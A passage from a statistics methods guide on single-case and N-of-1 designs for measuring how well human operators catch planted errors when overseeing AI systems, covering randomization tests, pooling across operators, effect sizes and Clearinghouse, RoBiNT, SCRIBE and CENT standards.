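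Manolov and Onghena avoid this problem by writing the expected pattern as a row of numbers. An immediate, lasting change is a 0 for each baseline session and a 1 for each session after it. A change delayed by two sessions has two extra zeros, and a gradual one runs 1, 2, 3 and so on. The researcher then correlates the pattern with the scores for every possible start date. In the example, the gradual pattern fits perfectly only for week 7, so the p-value falls from 0.75 to 1/8.

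No result could give a lower p-value than that with eight possible dates. The same limit applied to each child in a trial of a speech app that Saul and Norbury (2021) report in *A Randomized Case Series Approach to Testing Efficacy of Interventions*. They warn that delayed effects and learning curves weaken the ordinary version of the test. For our operator's result to reach a p-value of 0.05, the employer would need 20 possible start weeks. With the same minimum of four weeks before the AI and five weeks with it, the study would last 28 weeks. Testing every day would give more possible dates, but if the score falls by a tenth of an error a day, neighbouring dates would be almost impossible to tell apart.

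The researcher also has to predict the right pattern of change. Manolov and Onghena reanalyse data from recreational runners who were learning to take quicker steps in time to a beat. One runner improved at once and soon levelled off. That runner's record gives a p-value of 1/5, the lowest possible, when tested as an abrupt change, but a p-value of 1 when tested as a steady climb. Researchers have little evidence on how an operator's control changes over months, so they may have to specify two or three patterns in advance and correct for testing them all. Manolov and Onghena have not yet simulated how often their method would detect real effects.

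For an aid that the researcher can switch on and off at random, Liang and Recht offer a different approach. They treat each day's score as a sum of effects from that day's condition and the conditions before it:

*y*ₜ = *g*₀*x*ₜ + *g*₁*x*ₜ₋₁ + *g*₂*x*ₜ₋₂ + … + *e*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the score on day *t*, and *x* is 1 on days with the aid and 0 on days without it. Each *g* is the effect of having had the aid a given number of days earlier, and *e*ₜ is everything else that affects the score. With enough random switches, the researcher can estimate how the effect accumulates instead of waiting for it to wash out. But like Daza's, the model assumes that a day with the aid has the same effect in week 6 as in week 1.

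### What one record can establish

A clear record from a well-run reversal or N-of-1 study can show that an aid changed one operator's score during the study. Eva's record is clear enough that an employer could reasonably keep her pause.

The p-value isn't the probability that the pause is useless, which also depends on how likely the pause seemed to work before the trial. Suppose only one in ten such aids works, and an eight-pair trial detects a working one about nine times in ten. Nearly a third of the results below 0.05 would then come from aids that do nothing. A p-value of 0.008 is more convincing than one just under 0.05, but an aid that seemed unlikely to work still deserves a second trial.

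A disappointing result is harder to interpret. If the pause really raised Eva's hit rate from 60% to 78%, and only luck varied from day to day, a trial of eight pairs would have about a nine in ten chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. If the pause raised her rate only to 69%, the chance would be a little under half, and sixteen pairs would raise it to about three in four. A p-value of 0.2 after a short trial is therefore weak evidence about whether the pause helps. The confidence interval is more useful because it shows how large a benefit the trial could have missed.

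One operator's record can't show that the effect will last beyond the study or that another operator would benefit. If the operator's score drifts downwards after AI is introduced once, even a low p-value doesn't rule out causes other than the AI, which is the weakness of an A-B comparison.

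## Combining results across operators

If a handful of code reviewers have tried an aid, a researcher can estimate how much it typically helps, how much its effect differs from person to person, and what to expect when the next person uses it. An employer with fifty reviewers can use these estimates to decide whether to adopt the aid, since it can't run a separate trial on each reviewer first.

In a hypothetical example, five operators each work for twelve days, with a forced pause on six days chosen at random. Every day contains 20 planted errors, so each operator faces 120 with the pause and 120 without it. The difference between an operator's two hit rates has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

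| Operator | Gain in hit rate with the pause (percentage points) | 95% interval from the operator's own data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 6 to 30 |
| 2 | 22 | 10 to 34 |
| 3 | 5 | −7 to 17 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 to 27 |
| 5 | −3 | −15 to 9 |

### Counting successes

The quickest way to summarize the results is to count the operators who improved with the pause, and four of the five did. That isn't strong evidence, because if the pause did nothing, at least four of the five would improve by chance about 19% of the time. Counting also gives a gain of 5 points the same weight as a gain of 22.

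A stricter count includes only operators whose own record gives a one-sided p-value below 0.05, which here takes a gain of about 10 points. Three of the five operators pass this test and two fail, but that split doesn't show that some people respond to the pause and others don't. If the pause added exactly 11.4 points to everyone's true hit rate, each operator would have about a 60% chance of passing, given a standard error of 6, so we would expect three of the five to pass.

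Counting by eye can also mislead because people may improve for reasons other than the treatment. In *Components of Behavioral Parent Training for Children With Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (2023), Hornstra, Onghena and colleagues taught the parents of six children to give clearer rules and instructions, and later also to use praise and planned ignoring. The researchers drew the two start dates at random for each family, and parents rated their child's behaviour every weekday. Most of the children's graphs showed improvement in both phases, so someone counting them would have reported a success. But randomization tests found no evidence that the second set of techniques added anything to the first.

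Combining the p-values keeps more information than counting how many fall below 0.05. Saul and Norbury describe doing this with Stouffer's method, which converts each p-value into a *z* score, adds the scores and divides by the square root of the number of people. The five operators' scores are 3.0, 3.7, 0.8, 2.5 and −0.5, which add up to 9.5. Dividing by √5 gives 4.2, for a p-value of about 0.00001. The pause almost certainly helped at least one of these five people. The combined p-value doesn't show how much it helped, or whether it would help most operators.

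### The average gain and the next operator

The average gain is 11.4 points. The five results have a standard deviation of 10.2, but some of that spread is luck, since identical operators would still produce results with a standard deviation of about 6. Subtracting the variance due to luck leaves an estimate of how much the true gains differ:

√(10.2² − 6²) ≈ 8.3 points.

The standard error of the average is 10.2/√5, or about 4.6. With only five operators, the researcher should use the *t* distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for the average gain then extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the average, from about −1 to 24.

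This interval includes zero despite the low combined p-value because it estimates the average effect across all the operators these five people might represent, and five is a small sample when operators differ this much. The p-value concerns only these five, and it would be low even if the pause worked for no one else.

The range for one new operator is even wider because it reflects differences between people as well as uncertainty about the average. The two standard deviations combine to √(8.3² + 4.6²), or about 9.4 points. The usual formula multiplies this by 3.18, the *t* value for 3 degrees of freedom, because the researcher must estimate the spread as well as the average. The predicted gain for the next operator is therefore between about −19 and 41, with roughly one chance in six that the pause would lower that person's hit rate. An employer could reasonably offer the pause to a sixth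 operator on this evidence, but should keep planting errors to find out whether it helps.

All five operators did the same number of sessions, so a simple average is appropriate. When session counts differ, the researcher has to choose weights. Weighting by precision alone would give an operator with four times as many sessions four times the weight. If true gains vary between operators as much as they seem to here, that is far too much, because extra sessions only improve the estimate for that one operator. Accounting for this variation reduces the ratio to about 1.35 to 1.

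*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), a study of developers' proposed code changes, shows that the choice of weights affects which effect is estimated as well as how precisely. Weighting every developer equally estimated the effect for a typical developer, while weighting every code change equally estimated the effect on a typical change. The first estimate was much less precise because most developers had proposed only a few changes.

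The researcher also needs a measure that is worth averaging. *Introduction to Case-Specific Effect Sizes* lists several families, including overlap measures, standardized differences and percentage changes, and concludes that none suits every design. A popular one has been the percentage of non-overlapping data, which is the share of sessions with the aid that beat the best baseline session. In the first two phases of the earlier reversal study, five of the six days with the written reason beat the best baseline day, or 83%. If the reviewer had happened to catch 17 errors instead of 14 on that baseline day, the percentage would have dropped to 17%, although the average gain would have shrunk by only half an error.

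*Harnessing Available Evidence in Single-Case Experimental Studies* (Van den Noortgate and Onghena, 2024) cites a review which found that most of the 178 syntheses of single-case research published between 1985 and 2015 used this measure. Van den Noortgate and Onghena add that the measure's sampling variance is unknown, so researchers can't weight the results by precision or calculate a proper interval for the average.

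### A multilevel model

Averaging five finished gains discards the daily scores behind them. A multilevel model instead analyses every session from every operator at once. For session *i* of operator *j*, the basic two-level version is

*y*ᵢⱼ = (β₀ + *u*₀ⱼ) + (β₁ + *u*₁ⱼ)*D*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

- *y*ᵢⱼ is the hit rate in that session.
- *D*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the pause was on and 0 if it was off.
- β₀ is the average hit rate without the pause, across operators.
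- *u*₀ⱼ is how far operator *j*'s own hit rate without the pause lies above or below that average.
- β₁ is the average gain from the pause.
- *u*₁ⱼ is how far operator *j*'s gain differs from the average gain.
- *e*ᵢⱼ is whatever else moved the score that day, such as luck or a bad night's sleep.

The software estimates β₀, β₁ and the variances of *u*₀, *u*₁ and *e*. The standard deviation of *u*₁ is the 8.3 points calculated above. The model can also estimate the correlation between *u*₀ and *u*₁, which would show whether operators who miss more errors at baseline gain more from the pause. To combine several studies, researchers add a third level, with operators grouped within studies.

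Adding the session number to the equation as a predictor separates steady improvement from the effect of the aid. In a concurrent multiple-baseline study, researchers can also add a term for each date, shared by all operators, which Van den Noortgate and Onghena describe as a way to correct for outside events. If a vendor's update made errors easier for everybody to catch from 9 February, those terms would absorb the resulting improvement. They would not absorb the effect of an update that helped some operators much more than others.

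The basic model also assumes that hit rates follow a normal curve, which is doubtful when they are near 100%. Van den Noortgate and Onghena advise particular caution when the expected number of successes or failures is five or fewer. An operator who catches 16 of 20 errors misses only four, so good operators will often be in that range. A binomial version models the odds of catching each error and avoids predicting hit rates above 100%.

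### Whether to believe the fifth operator's result

A multilevel model also gives a new estimate for each operator. Daza calls it "no pooling" when researchers analyse each person separately. Partial pooling combines a person's own result with the average, according to how reliable each is. If τ is the standard deviation of the true gains and *s* is the standard error of one operator's result, then

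pooled gain = average + [τ²/(τ² + *s*²)] × (own gain − average).

Here the fraction is 68.3/(68.3 + 36), or 0.65, so each operator's adjusted gain is about two-thirds as far from the average as their measured gain. The first four gains become 15.7, 18.3, 7.2 and 13.8. The fifth operator's gain goes from 14.4 points below the average to 9.4 below it, or from −3 to about +2.

The argument for using +2 is that pooling corrects for regression to the mean, so pooled estimates will be closer to the truth on average over many operators. The chance that the pause lowers the fifth operator's true hit rate is about 69% based on their record alone and about 35% based on all five records.

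But pooling is justified only if we have no reason to think the fifth operator is different. Suppose this person already catches 92% of errors without the pause. The pause can add at most 8 percentage points, so the other operators' large gains are a poor guide. They are also a poor guide if the fifth operator reviews a different kind of work, or has a visual impairment that makes a timed screen awkward to use. The researcher should either include such a difference in the model or leave the person out of the pool, and should decide which before seeing the results.

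The usefulness of each figure also depends on what the employer is deciding. If the decision is whether this operator should keep the pause, the pooled figure is the better guide, and it suggests that the pause is probably helping them little. Neither figure shows whether the operator can be trusted to check the AI, because both measure how much the pause adds rather than how many errors the operator catches. It would also be unfair to pass or fail someone partly because of what four colleagues did. That decision should rest on the operator's own hit rate, measured over enough sessions to be reliable.

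More sessions would also make the choice between the two figures matter less. If the fifth operator did another twelve days and still showed a loss of 3 points, the standard error would fall to about 4.2 and the pooled estimate would drop from +2 to about 0. A report should give both figures so that readers can see how much of the pooled estimate comes from the other operators.

### Bayesian versions

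The calculation above treats 8.3 as the true spread, but five operators are too few to estimate it precisely. At the 95% level, the data are compatible with a standard deviation anywhere between about 1 and 29 points. The fifth operator's pooled estimate depends heavily on this value. It would be +8.5 if the true gains had a standard deviation of 3, and −1 if the standard deviation were 15.

A Bayesian hierarchical model uses the same equation but averages over the possible values of the spread instead of using a single one. The researcher starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before the study, and the data update it. Weighting each value by its updated plausibility gives a probability distribution for each operator's gain.

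With so few operators, the prior can strongly influence the results. Konigorski and colleagues warn against a prior that treats every possible spread as about equally likely, because the results can then depend heavily on its exact form. They recommend a weakly informative prior, which rules out very little but makes absurd values unlikely. For hit rates, a researcher might choose a prior that puts most of the probability on spreads below 20 points, since it would be surprising if true gains differed by much more. The researcher should then repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors and report whether the conclusions change.

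A Bayesian result is often easier to act on than a p-value because it can give the probability that an effect is large enough to matter. Konigorski and colleagues report that in the trial of two diets for children with bowel disease, the researchers treated any change in stool frequency of less than 20% as too small to justify changing diet. They then calculated each child's probability of a meaningful benefit, a meaningful harm or neither. A few children clearly did better on the stricter diet than on their usual one, and at least one seemed to do worse. An oversight study could do the same, with an employer deciding in advance that the pause must add at least five points to be worth the time.

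Bayesian methods don't make up for having few operators, though. Van den Noortgate and Onghena report that in simulations, Bayesian and conventional methods gave very similar estimates of the average effect. With only three people, Bayesian methods with vague priors didn't remove the bias in the estimated spread across people. Good prior information did help, but nobody has any yet on how much operators differ in their response to a forced pause.

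### Comparing with group experiments

Suppose another team tests the pause by giving it to 50 operators and withholding it from 50 others. Group trials like this often report Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation across people. A single-case study can't get a comparable figure by dividing its gain by the standard deviation of one person's daily scores. That standard deviation leaves out the differences between people, so the effect will look larger than it would in a group trial.

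Hedges, Pustejovsky and Shadish (2012), in *A standardized mean difference effect size for single case designs*, proposed a measure for reversal designs that solves this problem, and extended it to multiple-baseline designs in 2013. In the terms of the multilevel model, it is roughly

*d* = β₁/√(σₑ² + σᵤ²)

where σₑ is the standard deviation of one operator's scores from session to session and σᵤ is the standard deviation of the operators' usual levels. There is also a correction for small samples.

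With 20 planted errors a day, chance alone makes an operator's hit rate vary between sessions with a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the operators' usual hit rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, the gain of 11.4 points is 1.04 within-person standard deviations but only 0.84 on the group scale. The smaller figure is the one comparable with the other team's trial.

*Estimating effect sizes*, a guide to software for calculating effect sizes, notes that the original methods assume the outcome is stable over time, so they don't suit an operator who is steadily losing control. The basic model also assumes that every operator has the same true gain, which is doubtful for our five operators. The researcher needs at least three operators to estimate how much their gains differ. Because the result is a single figure for the whole study, it can't show why the pause helped one operator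 more than another.

The guide also says that the group trial should have a comparable sample and comparable outcome measures. For planted errors, that includes the length of the test. If each session contained 100 planted errors instead of 20, luck would affect the scores less, and the same gain of 11.4 points would give a *d* of about 1.2 instead of 0.84, even with the same pause and the same operators. Researchers should therefore not compare studies with different test lengths by *d* alone, and should always report the gain in percentage points as well.

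In a paper commissioned by the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US education department, William Shadish, Larry Hedges, Robert Horner and Samuel Odom argue that standardized effect sizes are the best way to make single-case research accessible to policymakers. Without them, regulators used to reading group trials may ignore even a careful study of five operators.

### When pooling misleads

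Suppose we learn that operators 1, 2 and 4 used an old version of the AI, while operators 3 and 5 used a new one. The average gain was 18.3 points with the old version and 1 point with the new. The overall average of 11.4 describes neither version, and the apparent differences between operators may be due to the version they used. Within each group, the results vary no more than we would expect by chance. For an employer who has just installed the new version, the 1-point average is the more relevant figure.

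However, the researcher should have planned this comparison in advance. If two of the five operators share some irrelevant trait, such as working from home, they have a one in ten chance of being the two with the lowest gains. Someone who checks ten such traits after seeing the results will probably find one that seems to explain the low gains.

The mix of people can also change, as it did in the Norwegian colonoscopy study. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, the failure rate of proposed code changes seemed to fall from 22.8% to 11.0% after one model upgrade only because the mix of developers had changed. A statistical model that keeps operators separate avoids this error.

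Results are also hard to combine when studies use different measures. A ten-point gain on easy planted errors may mean less than a five-point gain on hard ones. Van den Noortgate and Onghena recommend standardizing scores only when studies use different scales, partly because standardizing exaggerated effects by about 15% in simulations with ten measurements per person. A correction removes that bias, but none can make an easy set of errors equivalent to a hard one. Teams that hope to combine results would do better to share a bank of planted errors.

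A prediction for the next operator also assumes that this operator resembles the people studied. Van den Noortgate and Onghena point out that single-case researchers often choose someone because they expect the treatment to work for that person. If a manager nominates five reviewers who are known to rush, a forced pause may help all of them and do nothing for a sixth who is already careful. Dropout also distorts the sample. In the diet trial, only 24 of 54 children completed all four periods, and they had better results than those who left, so parents who read only about the children who finished would expect too much.

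Unpublished failures may be the most serious problem, because readers of the published studies can't see them. Suppose the pause has no effect on anyone, and many teams each test it on one operator, with a standard error of 6 points. If journals publish only results with a one-sided p-value below 0.05, the published gains will average about 12.4 points, which is more than the average in our example.

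The published results would also agree unusually closely, with a standard deviation of about 2 points when chance alone should produce 6. Such close agreement should make readers suspicious, though they might take it as a sign that the finding is solid. Van den Noortgate and Onghena think selective publication may be worse in single-case research than elsewhere. The best protection is for teams to register each study before the first session and publish every operator's record, whatever it shows.

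### How much METR's developers differed

TFD's reanalysis of METR's second trial used partial pooling. TFD fitted a multilevel model that estimated a typical speed and an effect of AI for each developer, adjusting for how long the developer had expected each task to take without AI. The average speed-up was 7%, and the highest estimate for any one developer was 25%.

That 25% is a partly pooled figure, so the model has already pulled it towards the average, which makes it more believable than the best raw result out of 57 people. But TFD set out to describe the data and gives no intervals, and the developers completed only about 14 tasks each on average. We can't tell from the published figures whether the fastest developer gained 25%, or how confident to be that developers differ at all.

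Pooling also can't account for people who never took part, such as those who told METR they didn't want to work without AI. A prediction for the next developer would therefore apply only to someone willing to do half their work without AI.

TFD made a rough attempt to allow for the missing people and tasks. It assumed that half were missing and that they resembled the high end of the sample, then averaged an ordinary estimate with one based on the fastest developer, which gave a speed-up of 20%. TFD says that the method can't truly correct for selection and that it deliberately leaned towards high values. The increase from 7% to 20% still shows how much the estimate depends on what we assume about people who aren't in the data.

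### How many operators and sessions

The What Works Clearinghouse says its requirement of three demonstrations of an effect is based on professional convention. Three tiers may be enough to show that an aid caused a change, but three operators are far too few to estimate how much people differ.

Simulations suggest that much larger numbers are needed. Moeyaert, Dehghan-Chaleshtori and colleagues (2023), in *Single-case design meta-analyses in education and psychology*, reviewed 18 reports that tested ways of combining single-case results, nearly all of them multilevel models. They recommend more than 30 studies, with at least 20 measurements per person. A typical single-case study has about four participants, so this would mean well over 100 people. That standard is meant for a mature body of research, which the study of AI oversight doesn't yet have.

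Konigorski and colleagues advise extreme care when using models to estimate differences between people in a single study with fewer than ten participants, and suggest avoiding such models with fewer than five. They add that this advice comes from combining ordinary clinical trials and may not hold for N-of-1 trials. Hornstra and colleagues calculated that six children with 40 daily ratings each would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.6 standard deviations. They used a formula for multiple-baseline designs because none was readily available for their own design.

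A researcher with a fixed budget has to choose between more operators and more sessions from each. Konigorski and colleagues' rule is to recruit more people if results vary more between people than within them, and otherwise to study fewer people for longer. In our example, suppose the average gain and the spread stay the same and the researcher can afford twice as many sessions in total:

| Plan | 95% interval for the average gain |
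|---|---|
| Five operators, 12 days each | −1 to 24 |
| Five operators, 24 days each | 0 to 23 |
| Ten operators, 12 days each | 4 to 19 |

Doubling the days barely narrows the interval, while doubling the operators narrows it by more than 40%. The longer trial is better for deciding what to do about the fifth operator, since only that operator's sessions can show how they differ from the rest. Ten operators with 20 days each would be a sensible target for a first study meant both to narrow the interval and to guide decisions about individual operators.

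Even a large study can't precisely predict a new operator's gain. With thirty operators and the same spread, it would estimate the average gain to within about four points, but the range for a new operator would still run from about −6 to 29. The remaining uncertainty comes from real differences between operators, and an employer can reduce it only by finding out what causes those differences or by testing the new operator.

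## Published standards and how an oversight study measures up to them

Some published standards for single-case research are used to assess whether an experiment could have shown an effect, and others to assess whether the report gives readers enough information to decide for themselves. A report can meet all the reporting standards even if the experiment could not have shown an effect.

The design standards come from a 2005 paper on special education by Robert Horner and colleagues, the What Works Clearinghouse's rules, and the Risk of Bias in N-of-1 Trials (RoBiNT) scale. The reporting standards are SCRIBE 2016, for behavioural studies, and CENT 2015, for medical N-of-1 trials. All predate today's AI agents. The Clearinghouse reviews only education research, so researchers studying code reviewers will have to apply its rules themselves.

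### The Clearinghouse's thresholds

Kratochwill and colleagues wrote the What Works Clearinghouse's pilot standards in 2010. They took the requirement for three demonstrations of an effect from Horner's paper. The Clearinghouse kept that requirement in version 5.0 of its handbook but changed several others.

| Requirement | 2010 pilot | Version 5.0 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides when the condition changes | The researcher | The researcher |
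| Attempts to demonstrate an effect | At least three, at different times | The same |
| Data points for the top rating | Five in every phase | Six in each first baseline and five in later phases, or three in any phase where all the scores are identical |
| Data points for the middle rating | Three in every phase | Three in every phase |
| Rapidly alternating conditions | Five repetitions for the top rating, four for the middle | Five data points per condition for the top rating, four for the middle |
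| Sessions that a second person scores | 20% in each condition, with some in every phase | 20% overall, with some in every phase |
| Minimum agreement between scorers | 80%, or a kappa of 0.60 | The same, averaged over the whole study |
| Judging the effect | Two trained reviewers read the graph | Effect size and statistical significance |

The two agreement thresholds, 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.60, are not equally strict. Suppose two scorers each mark 80% of planted errors as caught. They would agree on 68% of the errors by chance, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.38. To reach 0.60, they would have to agree on about 87%. An oversight study should report kappa because an operator who is doing well will catch most errors, which makes chance agreement high.

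The handbook's term for carryover is "residual treatment effects". If a study alternates two aids, such as a forced pause and a written reason, a subject expert must judge whether the effect of one could carry over into sessions with the other. The expert bases this judgment on how the aids work and how far apart the sessions are, not on the study's data. If the expert and the reviewer both think carryover is likely, the study fails. The handbook treats the problem as less serious in reversal and multiple-baseline designs, where phases are longer.

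Eva's trial of the ten-second pause would count as an alternating design. It has eight scored days per condition, more than the minimum of five. The handbook also limits such designs to two consecutive data points under the same condition, unless the researcher randomised the order without restrictions. Eva's trial meets this limit because she paired the days, so the same condition can never occur three times in a row.

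### Reading graphs and measuring effects

Under the 2010 pilot, two reviewers trained in visual analysis examined each study whose design had passed. They rated the evidence as strong if the graph showed at least three effects and no failures, moderate if it showed three effects and at least one failure, and absent if it showed fewer than three effects.

Version 5.0 replaces some of those visual judgements with nonoverlap of all pairs, the measure used earlier to check whether a score had returned to baseline. Reviewers also use it to check whether the score was already improving before the aid was introduced. They compare the last three days of the first baseline with all the earlier baseline days, and a result above 0.85 lowers the study to the middle rating.

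With a six-day baseline, this check uses only nine pairs. If an operator's scores vary only by chance, up to one baseline in ten will fail. A nine-day baseline roughly halves that risk, which is a good reason to plan for more than the minimum.

The handbook rates design and effectiveness separately, and the effectiveness rating depends on the average effect and its statistical significance. The Clearinghouse has no procedure for calculating an effect size for some single-case designs, so findings from them can't earn an effectiveness rating. The code reviewer's 24-day record would have counted as strong evidence in 2010, but under version 5.0 it would probably get no effectiveness rating, because the between-case effect size that makes results comparable with group trials can't be calculated from one operator's data.

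### Whether the Clearinghouse still operates

The Clearinghouse was still reviewing studies in early 2026. In February 2025, Education Week's *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes ‘Sledgehammer’ to Education Department Contracts* (2025) had reported, citing people familiar with the cuts, that it was among the programmes whose contracts the US Education Department had cancelled. One of those contracts, worth $23.3 million, had lasted less than a month, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *What Works Clearinghouse Supporting and Analyzing Grantee Evaluations (WWC-SAGE)* page.

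That June the department said it would reinstate a contract to run the Clearinghouse. Youth Today's *Education Department reinstates some research and data activities* (2025) gave this as an example of work the department was restarting only in small part. But the Clearinghouse completed 271 new study reviews between October 2025 and February 2026, according to a notice in Education Research Report's *What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) new study reviews* (2026).

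The Clearinghouse's future is less certain. The federal audit office, GAO, reported in *Institute of Education Sciences* on 1 December 2026 that the Clearinghouse's parent institute lost 170 of its 192 staff in 2025. The institute has since hired at least nine people, most of them former employees, but it has no strategic plan. Researchers can keep using the published standards whatever happens to the organisation, but they may wait a long time for a revision.

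### Five data points or three

The Clearinghouse wants enough data in each phase to show the average, the trend and the ordinary day-to-day variation. In a phase with three data points, one unusual day can change all of these estimates.

The research division of the Council for Exceptional Children, a professional body for special education, objected to the five-point rule in October 2019. *Negative Effects of Minimum Requirements for Data Points in Multiple Baseline Designs* (Harris, Stevenson and Kauffman, 2019) argues that long baselines withhold help from people who need it. A pupil who can't add fractions has to fail the same test five times before anyone teaches them, and may become bored, discouraged or unwilling to try. Waiting for more data is worse still when a child is biting other children. Harris and colleagues would accept three points when the scores are stable and earlier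 records show that the person is unlikely to improve without help.

They also argue that extra measurements can distort the result. If pupils give up during a long baseline, their scores fall, which makes the teaching that follows look more effective than it is. If they tire of tests after the teaching, the teaching looks less effective than it is. An operator bored by weeks of checking could distort a study of an aid in the same ways.

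Version 5.0, published three years later, raised the minimum for the first baseline from five points to six. It allows three points when the scores are identical, as when a pupil scores zero every time. This exception will rarely help an oversight study, because an operator with a steady 60% hit rate on 20 planted errors a day would get the same score three days in a row only about one time in fifty.

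For measures like that, the Clearinghouse has the better argument. Averaging over six days instead of three lowers the standard error from about 1.3 errors to 0.9, and the operator is far from a floor that would make further measurement pointless. But in the 24-day study, about one more real error a day got through without the aid. Extending the first baseline from three days to six and the second from three to five would let through about five more. If those errors could hurt someone, the researcher should accept the middle rating and explain why.

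Harris and colleagues worry that journals will require the top rating for publication. That would be a mistake, since a study with three points per phase can still meet the standards "with reservations". They also complained that review teams could grant exceptions after a study was finished, which left researchers unable to plan. Version 5.0 largely settles that complaint by applying the same standards to every topic, though this makes them somewhat less flexible.

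A multiple-probe design, which is a multiple-baseline design in which the researcher deliberately skips some baseline measurements, can reduce the burden of measurement. This could suit oversight studies because planted errors take a lot of work to make and may themselves keep operators alert. For the top rating, version 5.0 requires a measurement from every operator in each of the first three sessions, three more in a row just before that operator receives the aid, and one whenever another operator first receives it. Harris and colleagues would require the three opening measurements only from the first operator to receive the aid.

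### When a practice counts as established

One good experiment isn't enough to establish a practice. Kratochwill and colleagues would combine single-case results into a summary rating only if at least five papers met the design standards, the papers came from at least three research teams in different places, and they included at least 20 experiments in total. Kratochwill and colleagues described these numbers as professional conventions that later research might revise.

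The requirement for separate teams guards against a result that depends on one laboratory's methods or one unusually persuasive trainer. The number of operators needed for 20 experiments depends on the design. In a reversal study each operator is a separate experiment, so 20 operators could be enough. Version 5.0 generally counts a whole multiple-baseline graph as one experiment, so 20 experiments would need at least 60 operators.

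Version 5.0 has different requirements for its highest effectiveness rating. The average effect must be positive and statistically significant, more than half the statistical weight must come from studies with the top design rating, and the evidence must cover several sites and at least 350 people. With four operators per study, reaching 350 people would take 88 studies, so oversight research is unlikely to meet this requirement without group trials.

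These rules weren't written for systems that change as quickly as AI models do. Five papers on a forced pause might take three years to appear, and by then operators would be using very different models. If the pause helped in all five, that would be better evidence than five studies of one model, because the next model will be different too. If it helped in only three, readers would need to know which models the operators were checking to interpret the mixed results.

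### How often published studies fall short

Published studies often fail these tests. In *Response Interruption and Redirection for Stereotypy*, MacNaul and Nguyen (2026) applied the Clearinghouse's rules to 42 studies of one treatment for repetitive behaviour, mostly in autistic children. They counted each combination of person, treatment and measure as a separate case, so the 109 participants supplied 277 cases.

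| Design rating | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the standards | 25 | 9% |
| Met them with reservations | 123 | 44% |
| Did not meet them | 129 | 47% |

All 123 cases in the middle row had too few data points for the top rating. Among the failures, the most common fault was having fewer than three attempts to demonstrate an effect (73 cases), followed by too little double-scoring (57). A-B designs made up 12% of all cases. Of the 35 multiple-baseline cases, 29 had only two tiers, so they could not have passed however well the researchers ran them.

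MacNaul and Nguyen attribute all 73 failures for too few attempts to A-B or two-tier designs, but the cases they list for those designs add up to only 63. A second rater checked half the cases and disagreed with the first on about one in eight design codings, so applying the rules takes some judgement. The review also covers a single treatment, and one participant could contribute six cases, so 47% is not an estimate for single-case research in general. The common faults are still useful to know, because a researcher can avoid most of them by adding a third operator or arranging for a second scorer before the study starts.

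Of the 144 cases designed well enough to go on to visual analysis, 12% showed strong evidence, 55% moderate evidence and 33% none. Only 16 of the 42 studies showed convincingly that the people giving the treatment had followed the procedure, and 23 gave too little information to tell.

### RoBiNT, SCRIBE and CENT

The RoBiNT scale has 15 items, each worth up to two points. Seven assess the soundness of the experiment. *The Effect of Probiotics on the Management of Pain and Inflammation* lists these as design, randomisation, number of measurements, blinding of the investigator, blinding of the assessor, agreement between raters, and adherence to the treatment. The other eight assess how far the findings apply elsewhere and how well readers can interpret them, and include descriptions of the setting and the measure, publication of the raw data, and replication.

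The total out of 30 can mislead. *The Effectiveness of Ultrasound Visual Biofeedback in Articulation Therapy for Children*, a review of speech therapy, rated studies scoring below 10 as having a high risk of bias. But a report could earn up to 12 points by fully describing the participant, setting, measure and treatment, publishing the raw data and analysing them properly, even if the experiment could not have shown an effect.

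The scale's five quality levels are more informative, because they depend mainly on the design. According to *Do single‐case experimental designs lead to randomised controlled trials*, a study needs full marks for design, randomisation and number of measurements to reach level 1. Level 2 has the same requirements except for randomisation, and level 3 requires one point each for design and number of measurements. Experiments with more serious flaws go into level 4, and level 5 is for studies that aren't experiments.

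Most oversight studies would lose points on blinding, because operators know when the aid is on. *Shared characteristics of intervention techniques for oral vocabulary and speech comprehensibility* left out the items on blinding participants and therapists because neither can be blinded in speech therapy. An oversight study could likewise leave out the item on blinding the operator, but it can and should blind the scorer.

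SCRIBE is a checklist of 26 items. Tate and colleagues developed it through two surveys of experts and a two-day meeting, and they say it makes no recommendations about how to design or analyse an experiment. Several items address problems that are likely in a long oversight study. Authors should report any change to the procedure after the study started, how they checked that people followed the procedure in each phase, the sequence each participant actually completed, and when and why anyone stopped. They should also publish each participant's raw data and state whether anything harmful happened, and in which phase.

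CENT covers similar ground for medical N-of-1 trials, with more detail about switching between treatments. *N-of-1 trials* says authors should report the planned number and length of periods, any washout, the method of randomisation, and how the analysis handled carryover, changes over time and the similarity between measurements from the same person. A companion checklist called SPENT covers the plan written before the trial, according to *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research*. Eva's trial tests a behavioural aid but has the structure of a medical trial, so its authors would do best to follow SCRIBE and add CENT's items on periods and carryover.

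### Two oversight studies, line by line

The 24-day reversal study is a fair test of these standards. We assume that the researcher chose the dates for changing the condition at random and logged every written reason, and that the scorer didn't know which phase each session came from.

In the weaker study, also invented, a software team tests a forced pause on two operators, Fay and Gus. Fay works for three days without the pause and then three days with it, and Gus does the same a week later. The team measures only the share of the agent's requests that each operator approves. It falls from 97% to 93% for both, and the team concludes that the pause improved the operators' control.

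| Version 5.0 requirement | 24-day reversal study | Fay and Gus |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher sets the dates | Pass | Pass |
| Daily scores available | Pass | Pass, if the team publishes them |
| Measure fits the claim | Pass: planted errors caught | Fail: approvals don't show whether anyone caught an error |
| Scorers agree | Pass, if a second person scores at least five days, with some in every phase, and agreement is high enough | Pass: the software counts approvals |
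| Nothing else changes with the aid | Arguable: writing adds an hour a day | Arguable: the pause also lengthens the day |
| No residual effects from another aid | Pass: only one aid | Pass: only one aid |
| Three attempts at different times | Pass: days 7, 13 and 19 | Fail: two attempts |
| Baselines overlap in time | Not applicable | Fail: Gus has no data from before Fay's pause began |
| Data points | Pass: six in every phase | Three per phase, enough only for the middle rating |
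| No improvement during the first baseline | Pass: 0.44, below the limit of 0.85 | Not assessed |
| Score returns to baseline | Pass: 0.61, below the limit of 0.85 | Not applicable |
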